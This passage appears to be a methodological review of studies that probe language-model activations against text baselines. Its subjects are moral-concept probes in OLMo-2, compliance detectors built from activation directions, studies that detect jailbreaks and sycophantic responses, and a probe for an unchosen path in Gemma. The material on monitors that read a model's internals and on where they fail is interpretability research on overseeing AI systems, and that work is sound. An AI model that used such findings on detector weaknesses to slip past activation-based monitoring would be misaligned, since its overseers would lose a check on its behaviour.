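| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 (+7.9) | 0.769 (+13.9) | 0.73 | 38% |
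| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 (+12.7) | 0.774 (+18.4) | 0.70 | 45% |

These margins are approximate because the floors and the probe scores come from different splits of the data. For the compositional set, the floor comes from five-fold cross-validation, which tests each pair once. The probe's score is an average over four random splits, each with 160 training pairs and 40 test pairs. The other three probes have only one split each. *Output Dilution* (2026), a companion paper on the same pairs, reports 96 test sentences for the standard moral probe, so one sentence changes a layer's accuracy by about one percentage point.

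Onset is the step at which a probe's accuracy reaches 0.70, which can happen before the activations provide any information beyond vocabulary. Two of the four probes are below their baselines at onset. At step 1,000, a classifier that only counts words labels the standard moral sentences ten points more accurately than the probes do on average. The compositional probe is about eight points above its baseline at onset, so it misses the ten-point margin. Only the syntax probe would pass the joint threshold at its onset.

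Across all four datasets, a higher floor also goes with an earlier onset. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that onset times cannot separate learning to combine words from the lexical difficulty of the dataset. The preprint adds that a higher floor goes with a higher final accuracy, but this is true only when comparing the two easy datasets with the two hard ones. Sentiment ends above standard moral despite its lower floor, and syntax ends slightly above compositional.

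Even the order of the last two onsets is uncertain. The compositional probe reached 0.70 at step 4,000 in two of its four splits and at step 7,000 in the other two. The syntax probe, which has only one result, reached it at step 6,000. Reblitz-Richardson describes the compositional curve as always lying between sentiment and syntax, but for onset steps this is true only of the average across splits.

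The property measured by the standard moral probe is the first to emerge, but under the joint gate it could become the last. The probe needs 0.96 and ends at 0.960, so rounding in the floor could decide whether it passes. A second table in the preprint gives 0.954 for the same probe at the same step, which would fail. The main runs did not fix the probes' random starting weights, which may explain the difference. The compositional probe passes by almost four points, even though it makes only 38% fewer errors than the word-count classifier, compared with 71% fewer for the standard moral probe.

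The fixed margin causes this unevenness. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later replaced a different fixed threshold, on the effective dimension of activations, with one set relative to a reference value.

The margin also depends on which layers are included. The mean over 16 layers includes layers where the property is hard to read, which lowers the probe's score but not the word-count classifier's. In the finished model, a probe on layer 7 alone scored 0.858 on the compositional pairs, almost 23 points above the floor of 0.63. The preprint's ten-point rule does not specify whether it applies to the mean or the best layer.

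The margin for syntax is large partly because the baseline is badly suited to the task. Swapping "finished" and "the" leaves the word counts unchanged, so a word-count classifier cannot detect the error, though it can detect some others, such as agreement errors that change a word's form. A baseline that counts pairs of neighbouring words could also detect unusual sequences such as "handed finished", and the margin over it might be much smaller than 18 points.

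### Sixteen test sentences and an untrained network

Reblitz-Richardson also trained a separate probe for each of the six moral categories. Each category has 32 training pairs and 8 test pairs, or 64 training sentences and 16 test sentences. That is very little training data for a probe with 2,049 parameters, and each test sentence changes the accuracy by 6.25 percentage points.

The following scores are the highest that any layer reached.

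| Category | Step 0 (untrained) | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 68.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Care | 68.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Fairness | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sanctity | 68.8% | 75.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Loyalty | 62.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Liberty | 68.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

At step 0 the model has learned nothing, yet all six categories pass the 0.60 accuracy threshold in at least one layer, and fairness passes 0.70. These scores correspond to 10 to 12 correct answers out of 16. Taking the best of 16 layers favours lucky results, and earlier comparisons with untrained networks showed that random weights also preserve some information about the words. On all 96 test sentences, the untrained network's mean accuracy over the layers was 0.590, just below the threshold for a single layer.

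The ten-point margin would exclude these results if the word-count floor in each category is close to the 0.86 for the whole set. A probe would then need to score about 0.96, and since 15 correct answers out of 16 give only 0.938, it would have to label every test sentence correctly. This requirement would reject the untrained network, but it would also reject a good probe that made one mistake.

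Sampling noise explains the apparent order of emergence in the table (authority first, then care and fairness, then the other three) better than a staggered sequence does. The results come from a single run with 16 test sentences. At step 1,000, authority leads care by two sentences, and care drops back by one sentence at step 3,000. One version of the preprint's appendix presents the order as a staggered sequence, while another attributes it to noise and claims only that all six categories are stable by step 3,000.

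### Adding noise when accuracy stops rising

On the full standard moral set, mean accuracy reaches about 0.95 by step 4,000 and then hardly changes. Accuracy this close to the maximum cannot show whether the representation continues to develop. Reblitz-Richardson therefore adds random noise to the test activations at five increasing strengths, without retraining the probe. A layer's critical noise is the lowest strength at which accuracy falls below 0.60. If accuracy never falls below 0.60, the layer is assigned the highest value, 10.

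Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the mean critical noise of the standard moral probe fell from 10.0 to 6.1. In the early layers it fell from 10.0 to 1.8, while mean accuracy stayed near 0.95. Critical noise also differed between models that Reblitz-Richardson had trained further on different texts, although their peak accuracies were almost the same, between 0.740 and 0.750. It was 7.4 after training on moral stories, 6.9 after non-moral prose, and 5.6 after repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong".

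The compositional probe also had to meet a two-part rule. Its mean critical noise had to fall by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the standard deviation across the four random splits at both steps. It fell by 2.19, from 4.65 to 2.46, and the larger standard deviation was 0.84. Like the joint gate, this rule combines a fixed minimum with a comparison, but the comparison is with measured variation, so noisier data make the rule stricter.

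Unlike accuracy, these results can depend on the size of the activations. The noise has the same absolute size everywhere, but the activations may grow or shrink during training, and larger activations tolerate more noise even if the property is no better separated. The preprint lists noise scaled to the activations as a control still to run. Reblitz-Richardson later ran such a control in a comparison of two model architectures and attributed the difference in noise tolerance to activation scale. The compositional probe also starts closer to 0.60 than the standard one, so its accuracy can fall less before reaching that level.

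Critical noise also cannot show whether a probe relies on vocabulary or context, because a probe that relies entirely on words such as "betrayed" could tolerate a lot of noise. Reblitz-Richardson uses the compositional pairs to show that the model represents moral meaning beyond such words.

### Transfer to a construction absent from training

If changing one word changes a sentence's label, that word is a cue, even if it is mild. Reblitz-Richardson therefore neither expects a low floor for these pairs nor considers one necessary, and bases the claim on two other results.

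The first is held-out transfer. Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, repeating this until each construction has been the test set. In the finished model, the mean accuracy was 0.848, and the four scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. A word-count classifier given the same task scored 0.598. The probe scored 0.858 when trained on all four constructions, one percentage point above the held-out mean.

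The second result is that the probe beats the floors by 20 to 28 points when it is trained and tested within one construction, at least twice the required ten. The floors are 0.64 for motive, 0.59 for target, 0.61 for consequence and 0.57 for role reversal. The lead is largest on role reversal, where the probe scores 0.85.

Held-out transfer has an advantage over a fixed margin. A margin compares two classifiers on the same kind of sentence, so a shortcut that only the probe can use increases the margin and looks like signal. In a transfer test, a shortcut specific to one construction stops working. A probe that has learned only that "humiliate" marks the immoral half cannot use that word when the sentences are about who receives a loaf of bread. The change of construction also weakens the word-count classifier, which gives the probe more room to outscore it when the classifier's usual score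 is high.

On these data the second advantage is small. The word-count classifier drops only about three points, from 0.63 when all constructions are present to 0.598 in the transfer test, though Reblitz-Richardson writes that it "collapses". The probe drops one point. The ordinary test already keeps both halves of a pair on the same side of the split, so many of its words are probably new to the classifier too. The probe stands out in the transfer test because it leads the classifier by 25 points. Transfer makes that margin more meaningful, but the result still depends on the baseline.

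The transfer test also puts the onset at a different step. The untrained network scores 0.55, which Reblitz-Richardson treats as chance. The score reaches 0.667 at step 2,000, passes 0.70 by step 3,000, and levels off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. With a word-count baseline of 0.598, the ten-point margin requires 0.698, almost the same as the accuracy threshold. The probe would therefore meet both requirements by step 3,000 on transfer, but its mean accuracy across layers in the ordinary test still falls short at step 5,000.

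### Word meaning or context?

Reblitz-Richardson argues that a probe that relied on the identity of the contrast words could not transfer, and concludes that the model reads moral value from context. The first claim is largely sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A word-count classifier treats all words as unrelated, whereas a language model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. A probe that learned to separate "protect" and "welcome" from "humiliate" and "unwelcome" could therefore classify "safe" and "hurt" correctly without using the rest of the sentence.

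In six of the preprint's eight example pairs, the moral half has the more favourable word: protect/humiliate, welcome/unwelcome, safe/hurt, provide/deprive, innocent/guilty and protect/expose. The list of 47 banned words does not prevent this, since a word can be clearly negative without being as strong as "murder". The constructions also share at least one contrast word, since "protect" occurs under both motive and role reversal. The abstract states that they share none, while the methods state that they share almost none.

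The target pairs are evidence against the simplest form of this objection, that a probe only detects pleasant words. In the two printed examples, the moral half describes a "hungry" stranger or a "shivering child", and the other half a "wealthy" stranger or a "bored heir". A probe that labelled the half with more pleasant words as moral would get both pairs wrong. If the other 48 target pairs are similar, it would score below 0.50 on this construction, but the lowest transfer score was 0.80. A probe could still rely on a subtler property of single words, such as whether they describe people who need or deserve help.

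The differences between layers are weak evidence that the probe relies on context as well as the meanings of single words. After the first few thousand training steps, the probe is most accurate in layers 8 to 10 of the 16. If the meanings of single words were enough, the early layers might do about as well, although the middle layers may also represent those meanings more clearly. The untrained network's low score doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because at step 0 the model has learned neither word meanings nor how to combine them.

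Reblitz-Richardson considers role reversal the decisive case, because the same components appear in both halves of a pair. But the printed examples do not exchange roles. One replaces "innocent" with "guilty", and the other replaces "protect" with "expose" and changes a few words after it. In a true reversal, the nurse might protect the child from the thief in one sentence and the thief from the child in the other. Both sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order could do no better than chance, even if it had accurate information about the meaning of every word. A high score on such pairs would be much stronger evidence that the model uses context.

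Reblitz-Richardson also describes three standard controls for the original moral probe but reports no results for them. The first holds out every pair with a given word, such as "betray", and tests the probe on those pairs. The second paraphrases the test sentences. The third breaks the connection between the label and surface features such as sentence length. In one version of the preprint, Reblitz-Richardson promises the results for the submitted paper. In another, Reblitz-Richardson leaves the second control to future work and argues that the compositional result makes the first and third unnecessary.

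That argument is only partly convincing. The transfer test separates the probe from most of its training words, but it uses different sentences, so it cannot show what the original probe learned from "betrayed" and "greeted". It also does not rule out a surface feature that all four constructions share. The length check allows the halves of a pair to differ by two words and does not balance which half is longer. In the two printed pairs with unequal lengths, the immoral half is longer. Two pairs are far too few to establish a pattern, but a length-only baseline would be easy to run on all 200.

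The most useful comparison to add is a baseline that captures word meanings but ignores context. Reblitz-Richardson could average the model's word embeddings over each sentence, before any layer has combined them, and train the same linear probe on the result. Pimentel and colleagues' information gain uses a similar comparison for single words. If this baseline also transferred at about 0.60, the 25-point lead would be strong evidence that the model uses context. If it reached 0.80, most of the lead would come from the meanings of individual words.

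## Compliance detectors: a margin over the strongest simple baseline

A probe that beats one word-count classifier, such as the floor in the OLMo-2 study, can still lose to another simple baseline. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, therefore compared a detector with seven baselines and counted only its lead over the strongest. They work at the company Lexsi Labs and designed the detector themselves. It narrowly failed their test.

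A compliance detector flags conduct that breaks a written rule. If a rule requires a company to delete personal data within ninety days, the detector should flag a case where the company kept it for four hundred days. Companies increasingly use a guard model for this, which is a separate language model fine-tuned to classify text. Sadhu and colleagues instead use the activations of the model they want to monitor.

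### A direction from labelled pairs

The detector starts from pairs of texts, one compliant and one in violation. Sadhu and colleagues run both through the model and record the activations at the last token. For a given layer, they average the activations of the compliant texts (*ā⁺*) and of the violating texts (*ā⁻*), and scale the difference to length 1:

*d = (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖*.

A new text *x* with activations *a(x)* gets the score *a(x) · d*, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. A higher score means the text looks more compliant. The method is called training-free because no optimiser adjusts any weights, but it still produces a linear classifier, so it can be used in place of a trained probe.

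The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OmniCompliance, a dataset of cases from 20 domains, including European data protection law (GDPR), American health privacy law (HIPAA) and the policies of online platforms. Each domain has 73 to 500 pairs. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% of them to calculate the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set a cut-off and 20% for testing.

The detector is advertised as needing only ten pairs, but its mean AUROC of 0.952 in the main test comes from the full 40%, roughly 30 to 200 pairs per domain. With ten pairs, the mean is 0.939.

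Each published case consists of a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". The outcome reveals the answer, so Sadhu and colleagues deleted it. The detector's mean then fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, which suggests that the scenarios also reveal much of the answer.

### Eleven domains out of twenty

By their own account, Sadhu and colleagues fixed the rule before they ran any experiment. In each domain, the margin is

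*Δ = AUROC of the detector − highest AUROC among the baselines*.

A paired bootstrap estimates how much this margin depends on the particular test pairs. It draws pairs from the test set at random, with repetition, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculates the margin. The middle 95% of 2,000 such margins has to lie entirely above zero. Because the detector could pass in some of the 20 domains by luck, a Benjamini–Hochberg correction raises the evidence required in each. The detector had to pass in at least 12 domains and passed in 11.

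The table shows seven of the domains. One point is 0.01 of AUROC, and the room above the floor is the margin a perfect detector would have.

| Domain | Test pairs | Detector | Strongest baseline | Margin | Room above the floor | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | 100 | 0.964 | 0.894 (sentiment) | +7.0 | 10.6 | yes |
| HIPAA | 100 | 0.983 | 0.941 (sentiment) | +4.2 | 5.9 | yes |
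| Electronic money | 100 | 0.995 | 0.970 (sentiment) | +2.5 | 3.0 | yes |
| Crypto finance | 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 (sentiment) | +1.2 | 1.5 | no |
| GDPR | 100 | 0.863 | 0.862 (sentiment) | +0.1 | 13.8 | no |
| Online education | 72 | 0.997 | 0.999 (sentiment) | −0.3 | 0.1 | no |
| Discrimination in education | 16 | 0.875 | 0.887 (TF-IDF) | −1.2 | 11.3 | no |
| Mean of all 20 | – | 0.952 | 0.925 | +2.7 | 7.5 | 11 of 20 |

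The 11 passing domains have an average margin of 4.9 points, and the other nine average about zero. The failures have different causes. In crypto finance, the baseline is only 1.5 points below a perfect score, so the detector gains little even though it closes 80% of that gap. For GDPR, a baseline derived from film reviews leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the detector gains almost nothing over it. Three domains have 36 test pairs or fewer, so their intervals are wide.

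Every domain would fail under the ten-point margin from the OLMo-2 study. The largest lead is 7.0 points, and in 13 domains the floor is above 0.90, so no detector could lead by ten points there. Requiring an interval above zero lets a detector pass with a small but consistent lead, as in electronic money. It also makes the verdict depend on the number of test pairs.

The rule has no minimum score. A threshold of 0.70 would have changed nothing, since the detector's lowest score is 0.863, and it would have excluded very little, since even random directions averaged 0.714 on the test pairs. Sadhu and colleagues drew 200 random directions and chose the best of 17 levels for each (the embedding and 16 layers), using the same labelled examples as for the detector. A random direction usually separates the classes slightly at some level by accident, and choosing the best level selects for that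 separation. The same procedure gave random directions 0.50 to 0.65 on truthfulness and sentiment tasks, so the chance level has to be measured for each task and each search.

### Which baselines belong in the pool

Four baselines in the pool use only the text: TF-IDF, keywords, length, and VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a word list. The other three come from the language model itself: its preference for "yes" or "no" when asked for a verdict, a refusal direction that separates requests it refuses from those it answers, and a sentiment direction calculated from film reviews.

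The sentiment direction averages 0.914 and is the strongest baseline in 14 domains. TF-IDF averages 0.896 and is strongest in the other six. The refusal direction scores 0.863 and length scores 0.566.

A lead over a baseline that uses the model's activations, such as the sentiment direction, supports a different claim from a lead over the floors discussed so far. Beating TF-IDF suggests that the activations add information beyond vocabulary, while beating the sentiment direction suggests that the detector measures more than how bad the events in a case sound. The detector leads TF-IDF by 5.6 points on average and the sentiment direction by 3.8. Its average lead over the strongest baseline in each domain is only 2.7 points, because TF-IDF does better in some domains where the sentiment direction is weak.

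Taking the highest of several baseline scores also favours baselines that scored well on the test pairs by chance, which makes the rule stricter. Kazei describes a bias in the other direction, where comparing the best of 29 probe layers with the best of four text baselines gives an expected margin slightly above zero even if there is no signal.

In an earlier calculation, the detector passed in 13 domains, enough to meet the rule, but a filter in the code had silently dropped the sentiment direction from the pool. Another pass depended on a rounding error. The correction multiplies a domain's p-value (the probability of a margin this large if there were no true lead) by 20 and divides it by the domain's rank. For one domain, this gave exactly 0.03 × 20 / 12 = 0.05. The computer stored 0.0499…, just under the limit, so the domain passed until Sadhu and colleagues used exact fractions. The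 standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts a tie. If this tie arose with the full pool, accepting it would have given the detector a twelfth pass and reversed the verdict.

The preprint compares twelve models against a simpler baseline, TF-IDF alone. The leads over TF-IDF range from 5.3 to 6.8 points for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These leads are consistent, but they don't show that a model would pass the full test, since the main model leads by 5.6 points and fails it. To find out whether any of the others would pass, researchers would have to calculate the sentiment direction in each. One appendix also describes a column that counts passes against an incomplete pool and gives 13 for the main model, but the caption of the comparison table states that the authors withdrew this column because it did not apply the registered rule.

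### Benchmarks that words alone can solve

Sadhu and colleagues also trained word-based classifiers on seven public compliance benchmarks. They call a benchmark degenerate if the word-based score is high and their detector does not clearly exceed it.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Words alone | Detector | Room above the floor | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | verdicts written into the text | 0.982 | 0.784 | 1.8 | degenerate |
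| AIReg-Bench | human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 | 4.3 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | the choice of rule | above 0.90 | 0.871 | below 10 | degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | enforcement texts | 0.896 | 0.952 | 10.4 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | written verdicts and metadata | 0.879 | 0.700 | 12.1 | borderline |
| FlexBench | moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 | 19.8 | clean |
| IFEval | automatic checks | 0.574 | 0.628 | 42.6 | clean |

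On DynaBench, even a perfect detector would beat the strongest simple baseline by only 1.8 points, so we can't learn anything about the model from a detector missing a ten-point margin there. We would also need a large test set to show that such a small lead was not due to chance.

The shortcuts differ between benchmarks. On SafePyramid, a classifier that sees only the rule scores above 0.90, while one that sees only the conversation scores exactly 0.500. A classifier can therefore predict the labels from the rule alone. The preprint describes its word-based classifiers as blind to the rule, but this one sees only the rule. In AIReg-Bench, experts assigned the labels, but the style of the documents still reveals them.

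DynaBench shows that a floor also depends on the baseline's training data. The classifier scored 0.982 when Sadhu and colleagues trained it on part of the test set and tested it on the rest, but it did little better than chance when they trained it on the benchmark's separate training set. A probe should therefore learn from the same examples as its baseline. Otherwise, the margin partly measures the difference in training data.

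Whether a benchmark is labeled "degenerate" depends partly on how well this particular detector does. On OmniCompliance, the clearest example, the detector leads the word-based classifier by 5.6 points, and a better detector might have changed the label to "clean".

Even the two clean benchmarks provide little evidence for the detector. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The detector is 5.4 points ahead of the word-based classifier there, but in all seven categories it fails to beat a baseline that counts features of the response's form. On FlexBench, the detector leads by three points, but the intervals overlap.

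### Data from unseen sources

Sadhu and colleagues then combined eleven datasets on compliance and safety. For each dataset, they calculated one direction from the other ten and tested it on the one left out. The mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions chosen in the same way, so the detector transfers to new datasets to some extent. It had no margin over TF-IDF, which also scored 0.728.

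The detector and TF-IDF have equal means, but there are large differences between their scores on individual datasets. The detector scores higher on five datasets and TF-IDF on six. On OmniCompliance, the detector scores 0.783 and TF-IDF 0.523. On TRIDENT-law, a set of legal questions and answers, TF-IDF scores 0.865 and the detector 0.549, slightly below the random directions. If the gate required 0.70 and a ten-point margin over TF-IDF, the detector would pass on two of the eleven datasets, OmniCompliance and BeaverTails.

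Sadhu and colleagues attribute the 26-point lead on OmniCompliance to their removal of word shortcuts along with the outcomes. But TF-IDF scores 0.896 there when trained on the same domain, so shortcuts are still present, though they differ from those in the other ten datasets. The lead is better evidence that the detector's signal is less tied to particular words, than it is that the words contain no answer.

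The transfer also has limits. A direction from compliance data alone averaged 0.552 on safety data, and a direction from safety data alone averaged 0.476 on compliance data. The number of examples also matters more here. Ten pairs in total gave only 0.556, while ten pairs from each of the ten datasets gave 0.707.

### Does the detector use the rule?

A detector could beat every baseline without using the rule it is supposed to apply. Sadhu and colleagues tested for this by deleting parts of the text and recalculating the direction each time. The margins below are calculated from their scores.

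| Text that the classifiers receive | Detector | TF-IDF | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 | +5.6 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.931 | +2.4 |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 | −2.5 |

Deleting the rule changes almost nothing for the detector. Replacing it with another rule, from the same domain or a different one, also gives 0.955. Deleting the rule improves TF-IDF, probably because the rule adds words that interfere with classifying the scenario, and this removes more than half of the detector's lead. Part of the margin therefore came from including unhelpful words in the text baseline's input.

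This experiment alone does not show that the detector cannot use a rule. If the scenario already reveals the label, even a detector that could apply rules would do well without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote a new benchmark in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the label.

In one example, a rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second rule swaps these limits. One scenario describes a retail account with $2,500, and another describes an institutional account with the same amount. Under the original rule, the retail case is a violation and the institutional case is not. The swapped rule reverses these labels, so each rule and each scenario appears once with each label.

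The benchmark has 200 such sets of four cases. TF-IDF scored exactly 0.500, and the detector scored 0.501 on the main model and at most 0.540 on two larger ones. The best probe trained on the benchmark itself, a small neural network on the activations of Qwen3-8B, scored 0.670, which is 17 points above TF-IDF but below the 0.70 threshold. It labelled all four cases correctly in 11.0% of the sets, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so the threshold excludes a probe that detects some signal but can rarely apply a rule.

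The task is solvable. A language model that had to answer in one token scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 on 40 of the sets when it could reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues also tested Latent Policy Guard, a guard model that receives the rule in its input. It cited the right clause in 91% to 95% of cases, yet replacing that clause with its permissive counterpart changed only 7.1% of the model's verdicts.

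### Probes and text in three other studies

Other researchers report text baselines without setting a formal gate. Three studies from 2026 cover quite different tasks, and their results range from a clear lead for the probe to a clear lead for the text baseline. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, and the others give AUROC.

| Study and task | Strongest text baseline | Activations | Margin |
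|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and colleagues, ordinary requests | 86.0 | 92.5 to 94.8 | +6.5 to +8.8 |
| Choo and colleagues, misleading requests | 38.6 | 58.2 to 62.3 | +19.5 to +23.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.849 | 0.937 | +8.8 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Gemma4-31B | 0.802 | 0.899 | +9.7 |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | +13.2 |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | +4.9 |
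| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moderation | 0.874 | 0.836 | −3.8 |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, jailbreaks | 0.981 | 0.932 | −4.9 |

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request requires outside information, further processing, or a change to an external system. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right. The baselines were word counts, short word and character sequences, and E5, a separate neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. On 920 ordinary requests, the probes on all four language models beat the baselines, but none by as much as ten points.

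They also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The probes' accuracy falls by about 30 points on these requests, but their margin more than doubles because the baselines fall even further. If the gate required a ten-point margin and 70% accuracy, the probes would fail on the ordinary requests because their margin is too small and on the misleading ones because their accuracy is too low. The 70% threshold is severe here, since guessing would get only one request in eight right.

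A test designed to mislead text classifiers can also push them below chance. On requests with misleading cues about processing, the word-count classifier answered the processing question correctly 44.3% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The Llama probe scored 67.1%. It beat the word-count classifier by 22.9 points but beat E5, the strongest baseline on this question, by 11.4.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations distinguish eight kinds of step in a model's written reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. On three models, the probes scored 4.1 to 9.7 points higher than the better of two word-based classifiers. The Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919 on passages with vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, so it probably doesn't depend on a few telltale words. But GPT-5 assigned the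 labels by reading the passages, so the text must contain the information that GPT-5 used. The margin may show mainly that word counts capture that information poorly.

TF-IDF on the text scores higher than the detectors on two of the tasks in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. The comparison favours TF-IDF, because it had all the labels for the task, while the detectors were trained on one model and moved to another without new labels. The scores in the table are for Qwen-3B. On Mistral-7B, the jailbreak detector scored 0.669, more than 30 points below TF-IDF.

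Lee and Kondor, who wrote the paper, then built test sets in which positive and negative examples have similar vocabularies. The Qwen-3B detector's lead on toxicity grew from 4.7 points to 14.6, enough to meet a ten-point margin, and it moved ahead of TF-IDF on moderation. TF-IDF still scored higher on jailbreaks, 0.828 to 0.778. When they instead removed every example containing any of the 50 most informative words, no jailbreak attempts remained in the test set.

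Whether a probe passes can also depend on the model, even when the task is the same. Kazei's probe for refusals and wrong answers beats the text baseline by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, and it misses a ten-point margin on Qwen3-1.7B. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF detects sycophantic responses from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, and the probe adds 1 to 3 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, TF-IDF scores 0.84 to 0.88 and the probe adds 3 to 8 points.

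Reblitz-Richardson's study lacked a baseline that captures the meanings of words without their context. Bollepally and colleagues tested one for emotions by training a probe on averaged token embeddings. This baseline scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF, so including it still leaves the layer-11 probe with a nine-point margin.

A text baseline should also receive all the text that the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of systems that decide whether to intervene, reports that probes beat TF-IDF by a modest margin before the model reasons and by a substantial one afterwards. TF-IDF receives only the prompt in both cases, while the later activations also reflect the model's reasoning. Some of the larger margin may therefore come from text that the baseline did not receive. Training a second TF-IDF classifier on the prompt and the reasoning together would show how much.

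## Unchosen paths in Gemma: four baselines that must all be beaten

A language model's answer shows which option it picked, but not whether its activations also represented the option it rejected. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of the rejected option in Google's Gemma-4-31B. The idea comes from neuroscience, where hippocampal recordings show activity representing the possible paths ahead before an animal chooses one. Sadhu and colleagues had compared their detector with the strongest of seven baselines. Sion chose four baselines, each to rule out a particular explanation for a good score, and required the probe to beat all of them, but it failed. The study is a single-author preprint that tested one model on one artificial task.

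### A graph with two branches

Each test item, or world, is a small network of states with two possible first actions. In an invented example, action A leads through states K, L and M to a reward of 9, and action B leads through R, S and T to a reward of 2. The prompt lists the steps as separate rules, gives the rewards and asks the model to answer with only A or B. A separate program works out the best action, here A, and the states on both paths.

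The probe has to identify the second state on the path the model did not take, which is S in this example. It chooses among the six states between the actions and the rewards, so a random guess is right one time in six. Sion scores worlds in pairs that share a best action but differ in the unchosen branch, and counts a pair as correct only if the probe identifies the right state in both worlds. Two independent random guesses are both right with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.028.

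Sion originally wanted the probe to name the last state on the unchosen path. But in all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number. Moving the target to the second state removed this shortcut, but a program can still find the target by starting from the lowest reward and following the rules backwards. So even a successful probe would not show that Gemma looks ahead along the path.

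The state names in the test worlds do not occur in the training worlds, so the probe cannot have one fixed output per name. It instead compares the activations *z* at the last token before the answer with a list of numbers *e(c)* for each candidate *c*, the average of Gemma's input embeddings for the tokens in the name:

*s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)*.

Training determines the matrices *U* and *V*. In the version Sion selected, they reduce the activations and the name to eight numbers each, and the score is the dot product of the two sets of numbers. The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

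### Requirements before the gate

A failed probe means little if the model cannot do the task, because the model may never have computed the information the probe targets. Sion therefore required the model itself to reach 70% accuracy on easier worlds with two-step paths. Qwen3-4B got 9 of 16 right (56%), so Sion dropped it. Sixteen worlds are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A model that guessed would get nine or more right about 40% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 75% would miss the threshold more than a third of the time.

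In a second round, Qwen3-32B scored 61% and OLMo-3.1-32B 55%, while Gemma got all 40 worlds right. Gemma then solved all 60 two-step worlds in a new set. The main probing task uses harder four-step worlds, and Gemma solved 48 of 60 (80%). Sion kept only worlds in which Gemma chose the best action, so the results don't cover its mistakes.

Sion also required at least 180 usable pairs and at least 100 families. If either minimum was missed, the verdict would have been "insufficient" rather than a pass or a fail. A family is a set of 16 worlds that Sion derived from one graph by changes such as renaming states and reordering rules. Pairs from one family resemble each other, so 180 pairs from a handful of families would contain much less information than 180 unrelated pairs. The final test had 293 pairs from 200 families.

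Those pairs came from a sealed test set of 300 families that Sion opened once, after fixing the probe and the rule. Only authorisations and access logs protected the set, so an administrator could have opened it early. Sion used another 300 families to train and choose the probe. Across 408 fits, covering 17 levels of the network and several training settings, the best configuration reached a paired accuracy of only 0.030 on 77 validation pairs, while a baseline without activations scored 0.156. Sion ran the sealed test anyway, with the probe unchanged, because adjusting the method after a poor validation result would have made the test's conclusion weaker.

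### Four rival explanations

The prompt-average baseline is the same kind of probe, but it receives the average of the prompt's token embeddings instead of the activations. If it did as well as the real probe, knowing which words occur in the prompt would be enough to match the real probe's accuracy. The permuted-target baseline receives the real activations but is trained to predict the wrong states. Sion scored it on the true states, unlike a control task, which scores a probe on the artificial labels it was trained on. This measures the chance level for a probe of this flexibility. Sion trained three versions and used the highest score.

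The text-and-choice baseline uses seven features of the prompt and the letter that Gemma chose. It does not follow the rules from state to state, so it tests whether superficial cues are enough to predict the answer. The elimination baseline uses four probes to find the first and third states on both branches. This leaves the two second states, and the baseline picks between them at random. With four perfect probes, it would be right in half of the worlds and a quarter of the pairs.

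A bootstrap that resamples whole families gives a 95% interval for the probe's margin over each baseline. The probe passes if all four intervals are entirely above zero.

Unlike the joint gate in the OLMo-2 examples, this rule sets no minimum score for the probe and no minimum margin beyond zero, so whether a probe passes depends heavily on the choice of baselines. Without the text-and-choice baseline, the highest floor in the final test would have been about 0.020, and a probe that got one pair in fifteen right would probably have passed.

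### Six pairs out of 293

The probe's paired accuracy on the sealed test was 0.020.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Baseline score | Margin (95% interval) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt average | words in the prompt are enough | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) | yes |
| Permuted targets | the probe's own flexibility is enough | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) | no |
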